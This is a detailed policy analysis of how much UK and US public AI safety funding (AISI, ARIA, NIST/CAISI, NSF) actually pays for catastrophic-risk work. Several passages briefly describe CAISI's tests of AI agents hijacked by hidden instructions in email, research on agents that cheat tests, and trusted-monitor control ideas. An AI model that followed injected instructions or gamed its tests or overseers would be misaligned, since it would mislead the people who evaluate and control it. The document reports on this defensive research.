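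All four of these could count as catastrophic-risk work. AISI's objective was to reduce risks from misaligned AI, and it presumably chose Kahn's project because a better theory of learning might help with that. This approach counts the whole fund, but, as with treating AISI as a single project, the classification would stay the same even if the research moved to other topics. The range of 60 to 100 percent reflects both ways of counting.

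The sample also has weaknesses. It covers ten of the 60 projects and isn't random. AISI presumably picked its three examples to look good, and universities publicise the projects they are proudest of. The sample also includes all four projects that CIFAR announced, which overweights one backer's awards. These four don't explain the high share, because the range without them is 67 to 100 percent. Even a random sample of ten would have a sampling error of nearly 30 percentage points either way. AISI has published the titles of all 60 projects, so it is possible to code them all.

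The share of money can't be calculated from this sample, because only the four CIFAR grants have published amounts. Kong's and Jiang's grants are 165,000 Canadian dollars each for a year, or roughly £90,000, according to Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where they are fellows. The average across the fund is £450,000.

### Public and private money in the Alignment Project

The fund's total rose from "over £15 million" in July 2025 to £27 million in February 2026. Part of the money is private, though AISI runs the fund and people often describe it as a British government one. When applicants asked which organisation was ultimately paying, AISI said a coalition was and gave no breakdown.

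| Type of backer | Backers |
|---|---|
| Public, UK | AISI, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA |
| Public, other countries | Canadian institute (through CIFAR), Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic |
| Philanthropic and investment funds | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

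Only two of these contributions have a published value. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), or 21 percent of the total. The Canadian institute offered up to 1 million Canadian dollars (about £0.5 million). Public money from all governments therefore comes to at most £21.4 million, or 79 percent. The true figure is lower, because this calculation assumes that the other companies and philanthropies gave no cash.

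The lower limit of the public share is harder to establish. The ELLIS Institute names DSIT as the funder of its project, which pays for five full-time researchers for two years. That grant alone could easily be worth several hundred thousand pounds (the maximum is normally £1 million), so the British contribution must be more than a token amount. The public share is plausibly between a few million pounds and £21.4 million, and probably in the upper half of that range because AISI set up and led the fund.

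The £12 million increase in February poses the same problem. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of it, and the other £6.4 million came from some mixture of Microsoft, the Australian institute, the smaller funds and perhaps AISI. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that its grant paid for more of the projects AISI had already vetted, without creating a new programme or affecting selection. At the average grant size, £5.6 million would fund about 12 of the 60 projects. Renaissance Philanthropy is listed as a backer but also helps to administer OpenAI's grant, so it may not have contributed money of its own.

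Amazon offered up to £5 million of computing credits, and the launch announcement, the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, doesn't make clear whether the £15 million included them. They seem to have been additional, since AISI told applicants that it had £15 million "available for distribution" to research proposals, and Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, mentions the credits as an addition to the funding. The venture capital offered to alignment start-ups doesn't belong in a grant total, since investors expect their money back.

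Each winning institution signs a funding agreement with the backer paying for its project, so AISI must have a list matching projects to funders. The government's annual grants register should eventually show the awards that DSIT itself funds. AISI suggested in its guidance that projects it funded directly should last four to six months, compared with six to 24 months for the fund as a whole, but the two-year ELLIS grant shows that project length doesn't reliably indicate who paid.

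### How one pound counts twice

The money for the four projects that CIFAR funded can be counted in both the Canadian and UK totals. CIFAR lists the projects among the 16 in the Canadian institute's research programme and also as part of AISI's Alignment Project, whose £27 million includes the Canadian contribution. The Canadian government can accurately report the money as Canadian spending on AI safety, and AISI can include it in the size of the fund it leads. Adding the two national figures therefore counts about £0.5 million twice.

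That is only 2 percent of the British-led total but a much larger share of the Canadian one, where these projects make up a quarter of the portfolio by number. The Australian contribution could also be counted twice, as could any money from UKRI or ARIA, once in the funder's own budget and again in the fund. OpenAI's £5.6 million could be counted as corporate safety spending and also, wrongly, as British public spending.

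The remedy is to record who paid separately from who ran the programme, and to base national totals only on who paid. Under that rule, the CIFAR grants count towards Canada's total, and the Alignment Project counts towards Britain's only up to the amount that British public bodies contributed. Davidson reports that the Canadian institute reserved its contribution for Canadian research, so the payer is easy to identify, at least in this case.

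### No second round in 2026

When the UK government announced the 60 awards in February 2026, it said that a second round would open that summer (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also told applicants on the fund's website to expect one, but later replaced that notice. It now wrote that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants (*The Alignment Project*).

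AISI gave no reason with the notice. Its staff may have been busy supervising 60 projects, or the backers may not have promised more money. Either way, the £27 million is not an annual budget. Most projects last between six months and two years, so the money will run out around early 2028. Unless AISI replaces it, British support for outside alignment research will then fall sharply. Officials called the £27 million "available" in February, while later versions of the website describe it as "awarded". That change may mean only that AISI had signed the agreements by then.

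### Responsible AI UK and Safeguarded AI

UKRI set up Responsible AI UK in 2023 with £31 million, about as much as the three AISI schemes have publicly committed in total. The University of Southampton leads the programme. The programme's largest early projects were on AI in health care, policing and finance. Its recent grants cover sustainability, the costs of deploying AI, skills and engineering.

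In the eight categories, sustainability belongs under social effects, and deployment costs and skills belong under adoption support. Responsible engineering could include some work on evaluating models, and an individual project might conceivably concern dangerous systems. But none of the programme's themes appears to be mainly about preventing mass harm, so the share of funding for that purpose is probably close to zero. The programme's name is accurate, since "responsible AI" usually refers to fairness, accountability and good practice. The £31 million is misleading only when someone adds it to a total for AI safety.

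Safeguarded AI is harder to classify and much larger. ARIA has committed £59 million to it over several years, which is nearly a full year of AISI's budget. Researchers build a mathematical model of the part of the world in which a powerful AI system will act, define what would count as harm there, and use a second system to check for proof that the AI's plans stay within safe limits. If the proof fails, the plan doesn't go ahead. Engineers already use such proofs for some aircraft software and computer chips, but nobody has done it for a general AI system acting in a messy environment.

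ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams that include specialists in formal verification, which means proving that a system meets its specification, and in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how structures fit together. Other teams work on how institutions would use the programme's tools. Many of these projects would look like ordinary mathematics to someone classifying grants by their abstracts alone, and the tools could also serve other purposes, such as making a power grid more reliable. The founders started the programme because they doubted that testing alone could make very capable AI safe. Most of the £59 million therefore counts as AI safety funding if judged by the funder's purpose, but a good part of it is doubtful if judged by what each team does.

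ARIA first placed the programme under a research area called "Mathematics for Safe AI". It now sits under "Trust Everything, Everywhere", beside a newer programme called Scaling Trust, and ARIA still lists funding as open. The new heading suggests a broader interest in whether people can rely on digital systems, but the teams' work may not have changed. ARIA is also one of the backers of the Alignment Project. One of its specialists described the programme and the project as complementary, so the same researchers could plausibly receive money from both.

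| Programme | Public money | Relevant share | What the share rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | Up to £4.0m | 0–25% | Titles of all 20 projects |
| Challenge Fund | £5m offered | 50–75% | The call, assuming an even split |
| Alignment Project | Up to £21.4m of £27m | 60–100% | Descriptions of ten projects |
| Responsible AI UK | £31m | Probably close to zero | Themes of its grants |
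| Safeguarded AI | £59m | Mostly doubtful | Aims of the programme |

The five programmes total up to about £120 million, but they run over different periods, so this isn't an annual budget. Safeguarded AI accounts for half of the total, and how it is coded affects the result more than any other coding decision in this section. Using the lower end for the other four, the relevant share of the combined money is about 13 percent if Safeguarded AI fails the test and about 62 percent if all of it passes. A search for grants labelled "AI safety" could easily miss Safeguarded AI because neither its name nor its current heading contains those words.

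## What does US money for AI standards and testing pay for?

CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, gets its money from NIST's AI budget, whereas ministers gave AISI a budget of its own. For fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), Congress gave NIST $1,847.1 million. NIST put $56.0 million of this under artificial intelligence, and about $11 million of that under CAISI. People who write about the subject often confuse these three totals.

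### Funding since fiscal 2024

Congress first funded the centre in fiscal 2024, when it was the US AI Safety Institute. It provided $10 million, which four senators had requested, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's press release *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Congress passed no ordinary spending bill for fiscal 2025, and a stopgap law covered the full year, according to Federal Budget IQ. Such laws mostly continue the previous year's amounts, so the institute probably had about $10 million again.

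The figures for AI as a whole come from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the agency's latest budget request.

| Fiscal year | AI at NIST | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | $10m in initial funding |
| 2025 | $51.0m | Probably about $10m again |
| 2026 | $56.0m | Up to $10m according to Congress, $11m according to NIST |
| 2027, requested | $73.0m | $27m or $28m |

NIST grouped its research under new headings for the 2027 request, so the figures for earlier years are a reconstruction.

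NIST also signed commitments for only $38.2 million of its $51.0 million in AI money in 2025, perhaps partly because it had 81 AI positions but filled the equivalent of 67 full-time jobs. For 2026 it planned to commit $70.0 million, which is $14.0 million more than Congress gave it for AI that year. The $12.8 million left over from 2025 would cover most of the difference. Measured by commitments, NIST's AI work would grow by 83 percent in a year, while the money from Congress grew by 10 percent.

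### A floor for NIST and a ceiling for CAISI

The fiscal 2026 spending act became law on 23 January 2026, according to the National Academies' page of excerpts, *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026). The act's explanatory statement provides at least $55 million for NIST's "ongoing" AI research and measurement science, and up to $10 million of that is for expanding the work through CAISI.

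Congress's $55 million floor guaranteed NIST an increase of only $4 million, because the agency already had $51.0 million for AI. NIST exceeded the floor by $1.0 million.

Almeida describes the $55 million as AI safety money, which is a poor description of most of the work. Measurement science means working out how to measure something so that two laboratories get the same answer. In AI, the thing measured might be the accuracy of a translation program or the error in a test score. Better measurements can make models safer, much as better thermometers help doctors, but under the primary-purpose test most of this work belongs in the rows for standards and general evaluation.

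The "AI safety" label fits CAISI's $10 million better, but only because the centre used to have "safety" in its name. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lennett, 2026) stays closer to the text of the spending package, which it describes as support for AI research, standards development and shared research infrastructure.

Congress also told every agency in the bill to submit a spending plan within 45 days of enactment, which for NIST meant early March. That plan should show how much of the $10 million CAISI was due to get. On 27 March, NIST's budget timeline still listed the plan as under review within the executive branch, as did the June edition.

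### NIST's larger total and smaller laboratories

NIST's total budget grew by 60 percent in fiscal 2026, and MacKenzie's group announced a "major increase" for the agency based on this total. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by two NIST officials, breaks the total into its parts. The table combines the March and June editions of the slides and shows amounts in millions of dollars.

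| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programmes | 857.2 | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| Buildings and maintenance | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Earmarks | 303.0 | 0.0 | 663.2 | 0.0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,460.0 | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

Earmarks account for 96 percent of the 2026 increase in NIST's budget. Members of Congress direct this money to particular outside projects, and NIST can't use it for its own research. Without earmarks, the budget grew by 2.3 percent, and all of that growth was for buildings and maintenance. Funding for the laboratories, which do the AI work, fell by $13.3 million before adjusting for inflation.

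The 2025 total was low because the stopgap law had no earmarks. From 2024 to 2026, funding for the laboratories did not grow, while the total fell by a fifth and then rose by well over half. The American Institute of Physics' budget tracker, *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026), leaves out earmarks, which gives a better measure of what NIST can do.

NIST's AI budget line rose by $5.0 million in 2026 within this shrinking budget, so its other laboratory work lost about $18 million. The 2027 request would continue this shift, raising AI from 6.6 to 10 percent of laboratory spending while cutting quantum technology from $90.0 million to $62.0 million and biotechnology from $57.4 million to $38.0 million.

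### The request to expand CAISI

All the new AI money in the 2027 request would go to CAISI, apart from a small adjustment to the existing budget. NIST justifies the increase mainly by arguing that a bigger centre would speed up innovation, the worldwide adoption of American AI, and American "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The money would pay for tests of commercial models, including tests for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats. CAISI would also analyse leading Chinese models and their vulnerabilities, and track AI progress in the United States and abroad.

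NIST wants $11 million of the increase for rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems, to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations that promote AI "that protects free speech and American values".

About a third of the increase, $5.1 million, would pay for staff. NIST would create 34 positions, including five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and one standards architect. Only two of the positions, both for senior cyber offence specialists, have a threat in their titles. Another $5.1 million would go to research contracts and other outside services, and only $0.8 million to grants, so most of the new work wouldn't appear in a grant database.

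Under the request's targets, CAISI would publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029 with the increase, compared with four in 2027 and five a year from 2029 without it. The extra $16 million would therefore pay for four more reports in the first year, at $4 million each. This figure is crude because CAISI also does work it can't publish, including tests for developers and other agencies. But the published reports are the only output that NIST has promised Congress in return for the money.

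**Why the figures for CAISI differ.** NIST's April submission requested a total of $27 million for CAISI, while Gates and Szakal's June slides gave $28.0 million. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the House Science Committee's briefing for a July hearing, explains most of the difference. The AI line would grow by $17.0 million, of which $16.053 million is for CAISI and $0.947 million adjusts the existing AI budget, mainly for inflation. The slides apparently count all $17.0 million as CAISI funding.

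The same $0.947 million adjustment may be why CAISI already has $11 million when the ceiling is $10 million, though no source gives a reason. Adding it to the ceiling gives $10.947 million, which rounds to $11 million, and the $16.053 million increase then brings the total to exactly $27 million. If NIST reached its figure this way, CAISI never went over the ceiling, and the $28.0 million in the slides counts the adjustment twice.

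Alternatively, NIST may have given CAISI an extra $1 million, since NIST's AI line is also $1 million above the $55 million floor. NIST may have read the ceiling as a limit on expanding the centre's work, not on its whole budget. Either way, the difference hardly affects the relevant share.

CAISI's existing budget and the new money for rapid testing are both $11 million. The committee's briefing conflates the two by describing the requested increase as including "a base of $11 million".

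### The 2027 bill

Congress had not passed the fiscal 2027 spending bill by mid-November 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version in May in a 32–28 party-line vote, according to Bloomberg Tax's *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratories slightly less than the administration requested and $119 million less than in 2026. NIST's summary of the House figures lists only whole accounts, with no separate figure for CAISI.

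The Senate was further behind. The Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) text, dated 12 November, was still a draft for members to amend. In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee recommended $81.06 billion for the whole bill, about $3.8 billion more than the House committee approved. The two chambers would still have to settle that difference.

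The Senate Appropriations Committee's text for a stopgap, the *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*, lets agencies keep spending until 11 December 2026 or until a full-year law replaces it. Stopgap laws usually hold agencies to the previous year's rate. Congress is very unlikely to have finished the full-year bill in the three weeks after the Senate draft, so CAISI was almost certainly still funded at that rate in early December. The 34 new positions would have to wait for a full-year law.

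A separate bill to write CAISI into law would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call. That is twice the ceiling but less than NIST has requested. Appropriators would still decide each year how much to provide, and could provide nothing. The House Science Committee (2026) text allows for the commerce secretary to study how much money CAISI should get and whether it should move elsewhere in the department.

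### What CAISI produces

CAISI lists five priorities in slides dated 27 March (NIST, 2026): spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, making American AI secure to use, and protecting it from adversaries. It doesn't mention mass harm or loss of control in any of them, although some of its projects concern both.

The table sorts the projects into the eight categories. NIST doesn't publish how CAISI divides its money, so the shares are assumptions.

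| Work | Category | Assumed share | Catastrophic-risk work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of models' chemical and biological abilities | Catastrophic misuse | 20% | Clearly |
| Tests of models' ability to attack computer systems | Catastrophic misuse or ordinary cybersecurity | 15% | Possibly |
| Tests of general ability in software, reasoning and mathematics | General model evaluation | 10% | Possibly |
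| Research on agents that cheat in tests, and on limiting agents' access | Loss of control or general model evaluation | 5% | Possibly |
| Tests of how easily attackers can hijack AI agents | Ordinary cybersecurity | 15% | No |
| Rapid evaluations of Chinese models | General model evaluation | 15% | No |
| Guidelines and statistical methods for evaluators | Standards and measurement | 10% | No |
| Workshops on barriers to adoption | Adoption support | 5% | No |
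| Management and partnerships | Events and administration | 5% | No |

Testing AI models for chemical and biological risks has the strongest claim to the AI safety label. CAISI chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security taskforce, which brings in experts from the energy, homeland security and defence departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Some developers also give CAISI access to their models before and after release, and waive their terms of service so that its staff can try to bypass the safeguards.

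CAISI has published some of its work on hijacking. An AI agent that manages someone's email may read a message containing an attacker's hidden instructions and follow them. To test for this, CAISI built an imitation of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It later built a system that searches for attacks by repeatedly keeping those that work best and varying them.

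Counting how much effort each successful attack takes measures security better than a fixed list of attacks, which tends to make models look more robust than they are. CAISI found Chinese models much more vulnerable than leading American ones. This research is useful, but it belongs under ordinary cybersecurity because the model is the target of the attack. One could argue for "possibly", since someone might hijack an agent that runs part of a power grid, but the examples CAISI built concern office work.

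The research on cheating is harder to classify. CAISI studied how agents try to get higher scores on standard tests without doing the task properly. People who worry about loss of control study the same behaviour, because a model that games a test might also game its overseers. A testing body would want to know about it anyway, since cheating makes its scores wrong. CAISI's call for information on agent security, which drew about 400 responses, is similarly hard to classify because it covered how to monitor and restrict what an agent can reach.

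The evaluations of Chinese models fail the test because their purpose concerns the quality of public information and competition between countries, which may matter a good deal to a government. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked for research on whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship, and CAISI has reported that DeepSeek's models advance the party's narratives. If CAISI also tests Chinese models for help with weapons, as its request to Congress implies it might, that part would move to the first row.

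CAISI's guidelines are standards work. It has drafted one meant to make the results of automated evaluations valid and repeatable, and has published others on statistical models and on monitoring AI after release. Its next ones will cover agent security and how developers can stop rivals from training models on the developers' outputs. The last will mainly protect American companies' products.

On these assumptions, 20 percent of CAISI's $11 million clearly goes to catastrophic-risk work and another 30 percent might, for a total of 20 to 50 percent, or $2.2 million to $5.5 million. If chemical and biological testing gets twice the assumed share and the other shares shrink in proportion, the range becomes 40 to 63 percent. If it gets half the assumed share and the other shares grow in proportion, the range is 10 to 44 percent.

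The arguments made for this funding are a poor guide to what the projects are for, as with the economic growth case for AISI. Counting only the money that NIST justified to Congress on safety grounds would give a figure of about zero. The coalition letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation organised in April also argued from American innovation and competitiveness. These arguments probably do affect which projects managers protect when money is short.

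### The rest of NIST's AI work

The other $45 million or so pays for work outside CAISI, much of it in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The slides describe the main programmes but not what each one costs.

| Work | Category | Catastrophic-risk work? |
|---|---|---|
| Revision of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations | Standards and measurement | No |
| Early drafts of standards for testing AI and documenting models and data | Standards and measurement | No |
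| Tests of systems that generate text, images, video and code | General model evaluation | No |
| Help for organisations that want to evaluate their own AI systems | General model evaluation | No |
| Benchmarks for forensic examiners who look for deepfakes | Standards and measurement | No |
| Cybersecurity guidance for organisations that use AI | Ordinary cybersecurity | No |
| Standards for high-security AI data centres | Ordinary cybersecurity | Possibly |
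| Pilot projects in manufacturing and cybersecurity | Adoption support | No |
| Public webinars | Events and administration | No |

The risk framework is a general guide to managing any problems an organisation's AI might cause, from wrong answers to leaked data. Because it has "risk" in its title, someone searching for safety work would most likely pick it out. The Action Plan asked NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which would cut some of the material on social effects without increasing the focus on catastrophe.

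NIST's draft cybersecurity profile covers protecting an organisation's own AI, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. It is for ordinary organisations that want to manage routine threats, though an attack that uses AI could in principle be catastrophic.

Data centre standards are the only item that may not count as AI safety. Planners at NIST, the defence department and the intelligence agencies want standards for sites that need high security. NIST plans a baseline standard with stricter additions, and its slides mention its existing work on securing supercomputers. The additions could help to prevent theft of a model's weights, but it is doubtful that this counts as AI safety, for the reason already given.

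NIST also buys AI tools for its own staff, such as coding assistants and transcription software. If any of the $56.0 million pays for these tools, that part directly funds AI adoption.

If the data centre work takes 5 percent of the $45 million, it gets about $2.3 million. Roughly 4 to 14 percent of NIST's $55 million AI budget, or $2.2 million to $7.8 million, then goes to work on catastrophic risk. Even counting all of CAISI's money, the share would be only about 20 percent, or 24 percent with the data centres. Calling the whole $55 million AI safety money therefore overstates the amount for catastrophic risk at least fourfold, unless NIST runs tests for dangerous abilities outside CAISI that it doesn't describe.

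If Congress granted the 2027 request in full, CAISI would have 37 percent of NIST's AI money instead of about 20 percent. The relevant share might not rise as fast, because most of the $5 million for publishing evaluations and promoting American values would not count as relevant. If CAISI divided the $11 million for rapid testing evenly between abilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats, the three things it is meant to look for, about $3.7 million would go to threats. That is 23 percent of the increase, and some of it would pay for cyber tests whose purpose is doubtful.

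NIST's AI budget line understates the federal effort because it leaves out what other agencies spend on the taskforce. Those agencies presumably pay the salaries of the chemists, biologists and cyber specialists they lend, so a joint test of whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent may cost CAISI little and the Department of Energy a lot.

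## What do US research grants for safe and trustworthy AI fund?

NIST does most of its AI work in its own laboratories, so American universities that want federal money for AI safety research mainly apply to the National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF has run one grant programme with "safe" in its title and also funds an institute on trustworthy AI. Each has a headline value of about $20 million.

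### The size of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals in February 2023 on how to make systems that contain machine learning safe "with high levels of confidence". NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of fiscal 2023 and 2024, on about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. NSF planned only these two rounds, totalling $20 million, and has since archived the programme.

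Part of the money was private. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF to pass on to researchers through the programme. NSF also named the Good Ventures foundation as a partner, but this is probably the same $5 million, because Good Ventures funds most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.

If the $5 million was part of the $20 million, the public paid $15 million, or 75 percent. If it was additional, the programme totalled $25 million and the public paid $20 million. The $15 million figure is more likely, because NSF gave $20 million as the total for all proposals under the call. In that case, reporting the programme as $20 million of government spending overstates the public contribution by a third.

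### The 2023 awards

In the first round, NSF announced 11 awards worth $10.9 million, slightly more than it had planned to spend, and summarised each in a sentence or two. Nearly all the projects belong under general model evaluation, so the eight categories don't separate them well, and the table sorts them by the kind of system they study instead.

| Project | Universities | System studied | Catastrophic-risk work? |
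|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor that watches robots and self-driving cars and intervenes | Princeton | Physical | No |
| Learning systems for power grids in rare conditions | Virginia Tech, Berkeley | Physical | No |
| Reinforcement learning for robots, with mathematical guarantees | Pennsylvania | Physical | No |
| Autonomous systems that adapt to unexpected obstacles | Illinois, South Carolina | Physical | No |
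| Balancing risk against learning in unknown environments | Pennsylvania, Berkeley | Physical | No |
| Rare but realistic crash scenarios for self-driving software | Virginia | Physical | No |
| Safety assessment of autonomous systems | Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Physical | No |
| Detecting data unlike anything in training | Wisconsin–Madison | General methods | No |
| Reinforcement learning that accounts for the spread of outcomes | Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | General methods | No |
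| Checks and fail-safes for generative AI | Harvard | Generative AI | Possibly |
| Constraints on programs that generate output step by step | UCLA, Illinois | Generative AI | Possibly |

Seven of the 11 projects (64 percent) concern vehicles, robots, power systems or other machines that act in the physical world. A few of these classifications rely on sources beyond NSF's summaries. For example, the summary of the Nebraska and Augusta project mentions only "autonomous systems", but the hazards in Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* are collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians. The classification of the project on balancing risk against learning is the least certain of the seven, because NSF's summary names no machine.

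Harvard's project is the strongest candidate for catastrophic-risk work. Its title refers to a theory of generative AI safety in the "Near and Long Term", and the researchers want assurances that systems will not stray from their intended behaviour. But NSF doesn't mention mass harm, and the same assurances would be useful for ordinary products such as a bank's chatbot. The UCLA and Illinois project aims to align AI with human values, prevent discrimination and build public trust, and any of these could be its main aim.

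The relevant share is 0 to 18 percent of projects. NSF's announcement doesn't give the size of each grant, but neither generative AI project can have received more than $1.5 million, so together they account for at most $3.0 million, or 28 percent of the money. Counting the two projects on general methods would raise the upper end to 36 percent of projects, but nothing in their summaries supports including them.

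Publicity is a poor guide to what these awards fund. Penn's GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory, discussed ChatGPT and Google's Bard in its article about the new programme, but neither of Penn's two projects is about chatbots.

### Why the money went to control engineers

The call covered more topics than the winning projects did. NSF's examples of undesirable behaviour included a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what alignment researchers worry about. NSF also mentioned methods for inspecting the internal logic of a trained model to find problems that outside testing would miss. Classifying the programme by its call would therefore have given it a higher relevant share than its awards justify. The estimated share of 50 to 75 percent for AISI's Challenge Fund may also be too high, because it rests on a call alone.

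NSF's rules probably account for some of the difference. Applicants had to define safety precisely for their system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and show how they would check it. Larger projects also needed experiments on an actual learning system. These requirements are easy to meet for drone controllers but hard to meet for research on whether a language model has hidden aims. NSF also ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries, which excluded most work on misuse.

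*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which describes a meeting of the programme's grant-holders and other researchers, supports this explanation. Most of the grant-holders came from control theory, formal methods or the study of cyber-physical systems, which combine software with machinery. The organisers said safety in control and robotics was the catalyst for the programme, and they invited specialists in language models and learning theory to widen the discussion.

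There is a reasonable argument for counting more of this work. The Illinois and South Carolina team calls its design "Data-enabled Simplex", after an older arrangement in which a simple controller that engineers have verified takes over when a more capable but unverified one is about to do something unsafe. Researchers who work on controlling advanced AI want a similar arrangement, in which a trusted system monitors an untrusted one. Open Philanthropy listed its $5 million under potential risks from advanced AI, presumably in the hope that such methods would also work there.

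These methods can carry over only if someone can define the safe region. One of the workshop's examples was a quadrotor that doesn't hit the ceiling, which an engineer can write as a limit on height. Nobody knows how to write the equivalent limit for an AI agent with access to a company's computers. The participants also acknowledged that formal verification scales badly and often can't deal with properties that depend on meaning. Even if the methods transfer one day, that would be a side effect, which the primary-purpose test doesn't count.

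Open Philanthropy and NSF could therefore reasonably classify the same dollar differently. The $5 million in private money would more than cover the two generative AI projects, which can have cost at most $3.0 million together. If NSF would have funded only the robotics without its partner, public money added nothing to catastrophic-risk work in that round. NSF has not published which funder paid for which project.

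### The 2024 round

NSF made the second group of awards in the summer and autumn of 2024. Applicants had to begin their titles with "SLES", so the awards can be found by entering that term in the NSF award search. A project shared between universities usually has one record for each university, so there are more records than projects. For example, Arizona State University's record for *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* shows $750,000, which is only its share of the 2023 project with Michigan and Ohio State.

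Three projects give some idea of the round. The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* describes the largest, a $1,499,417 grant for robots that help older people stay in their homes. CPS-VO, an online community for researchers on cyber-physical systems, lists a Purdue project that tests and repairs self-driving software in near-collisions. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* explains a $400,000 award with the example of a drone that has to avoid telephone poles and people.

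The remaining project, at Illinois, concerns networks of linked data. Adams (2024), in *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks*, describes how a fraud detector can fail because its records contain mistakes or because fraudsters change their methods. Adams says only that the $800,000 came from an "NSF AI-Safety program". This was almost certainly Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, because the grant equals that programme's maximum for smaller projects and the team's leader attended its workshop for grant-holders.

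None of the four projects is mainly about catastrophic risk, but they are not a random sample, so the others could easily include one on advanced AI. If the 2023 ceiling of 28 percent also holds for 2024, the whole programme provided between zero and about $4 million of public money for catastrophic-risk work, over up to four years.

### Money promised and money spent

NSF planned to make these awards as standard grants, which commit the full sum at the start. A smaller budget in a later year doesn't reduce them, but the government can still terminate them.

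In 2025 the US government ended or halted NSF grants on a large scale. That spring NSF began ending grants that its leaders thought no longer fitted its priorities, and grants on diversity and misinformation were among the main targets. Separately, the government halted most NSF grants to Harvard in May and to UCLA at the end of July, during disputes with the two universities. Harvard and UCLA lead the only two generative AI projects in the 2023 round. Judges ordered the government in August to restore UCLA's money and in September to restore Harvard's.

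The halts probably affected both projects, although the university totals don't identify individual grants. The amounts in this section are therefore awards, which may exceed what the researchers eventually spend. USAspending should show any reduction after a termination. Arizona State lists its award as active until September 2027, so at least part of the 2023 round has continued.

New awards face a different threat, a proposed cut to NSF's budget. The administration asked Congress for $4.0 billion for NSF in fiscal 2027, $4.8 billion less than in 2026, according to the House Science Committee. That would be a cut of about 55 percent.

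### The institute for trustworthy AI in law and society

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) is one of the national AI institutes in NSF's *AI Institutes Hill Day Booklet*, a guide for members of Congress. The University of Maryland leads it with George Washington University and Morgan State University. It began in 2023 with $20 million over five years. NIST helps fund it, so adding NSF's spending on the institutes to NIST's AI budget may count some of the money twice.

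The founders of TRAILS argued that people will have good reason to trust AI only if those it affects help to design and govern it. The institute's four themes are public participation in design, learning methods that reflect what participants value, how people make sense of AI systems, and participation in governance. Most of this work falls under fairness and social effects.

The institute's projects fit that reading. In early 2024, its first small grants to its own researchers funded projects including chatbots that help people stop smoking, animal-like robots that support autistic people at home, and a study of how far people rely on machine translation. The chatbots and robots might belong under adoption support. Some of the institute's computer scientists study attacks on language models or ways to mark machine-written text, but that work is mainly useful for ordinary security and detecting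 fakes.

The share of TRAILS funding that goes to catastrophic-risk work is probably close to zero, as with Responsible AI UK. Adding the $20 million for TRAILS to the $20 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems would give a total of $40 million for AI safety. By the estimates above, no more than about $4 million of that was public money for catastrophic-risk work.

TRAILS's funding is less secure than a standard grant. NSF usually pays its AI institutes in yearly instalments, so the last part of the $20 million depends on future budgets. Its work on participation and fairness is also closer than drone research to the subjects NSF cut in 2025. An auditor should record the amount committed to date and treat the rest as promised.

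### The government-wide total

The closest figure to a federal total for AI research comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), which coordinates computing research across agencies. Each year the agencies report their spending by research area. AI is one of these areas, and the agencies also report AI work they have classified under related areas, such as robotics or cyber security.

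The White House published the first federal AI budget total in September 2019. Civilian agencies requested about $970 million for fiscal 2020, according to AI Index (2021), Stanford University's annual survey of AI data. After Congress acted, the amount was $1.1 billion, and the request for 2021 was $1.5 billion. The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, at $10 million a year, would have been less than 1 percent of the 2021 request.

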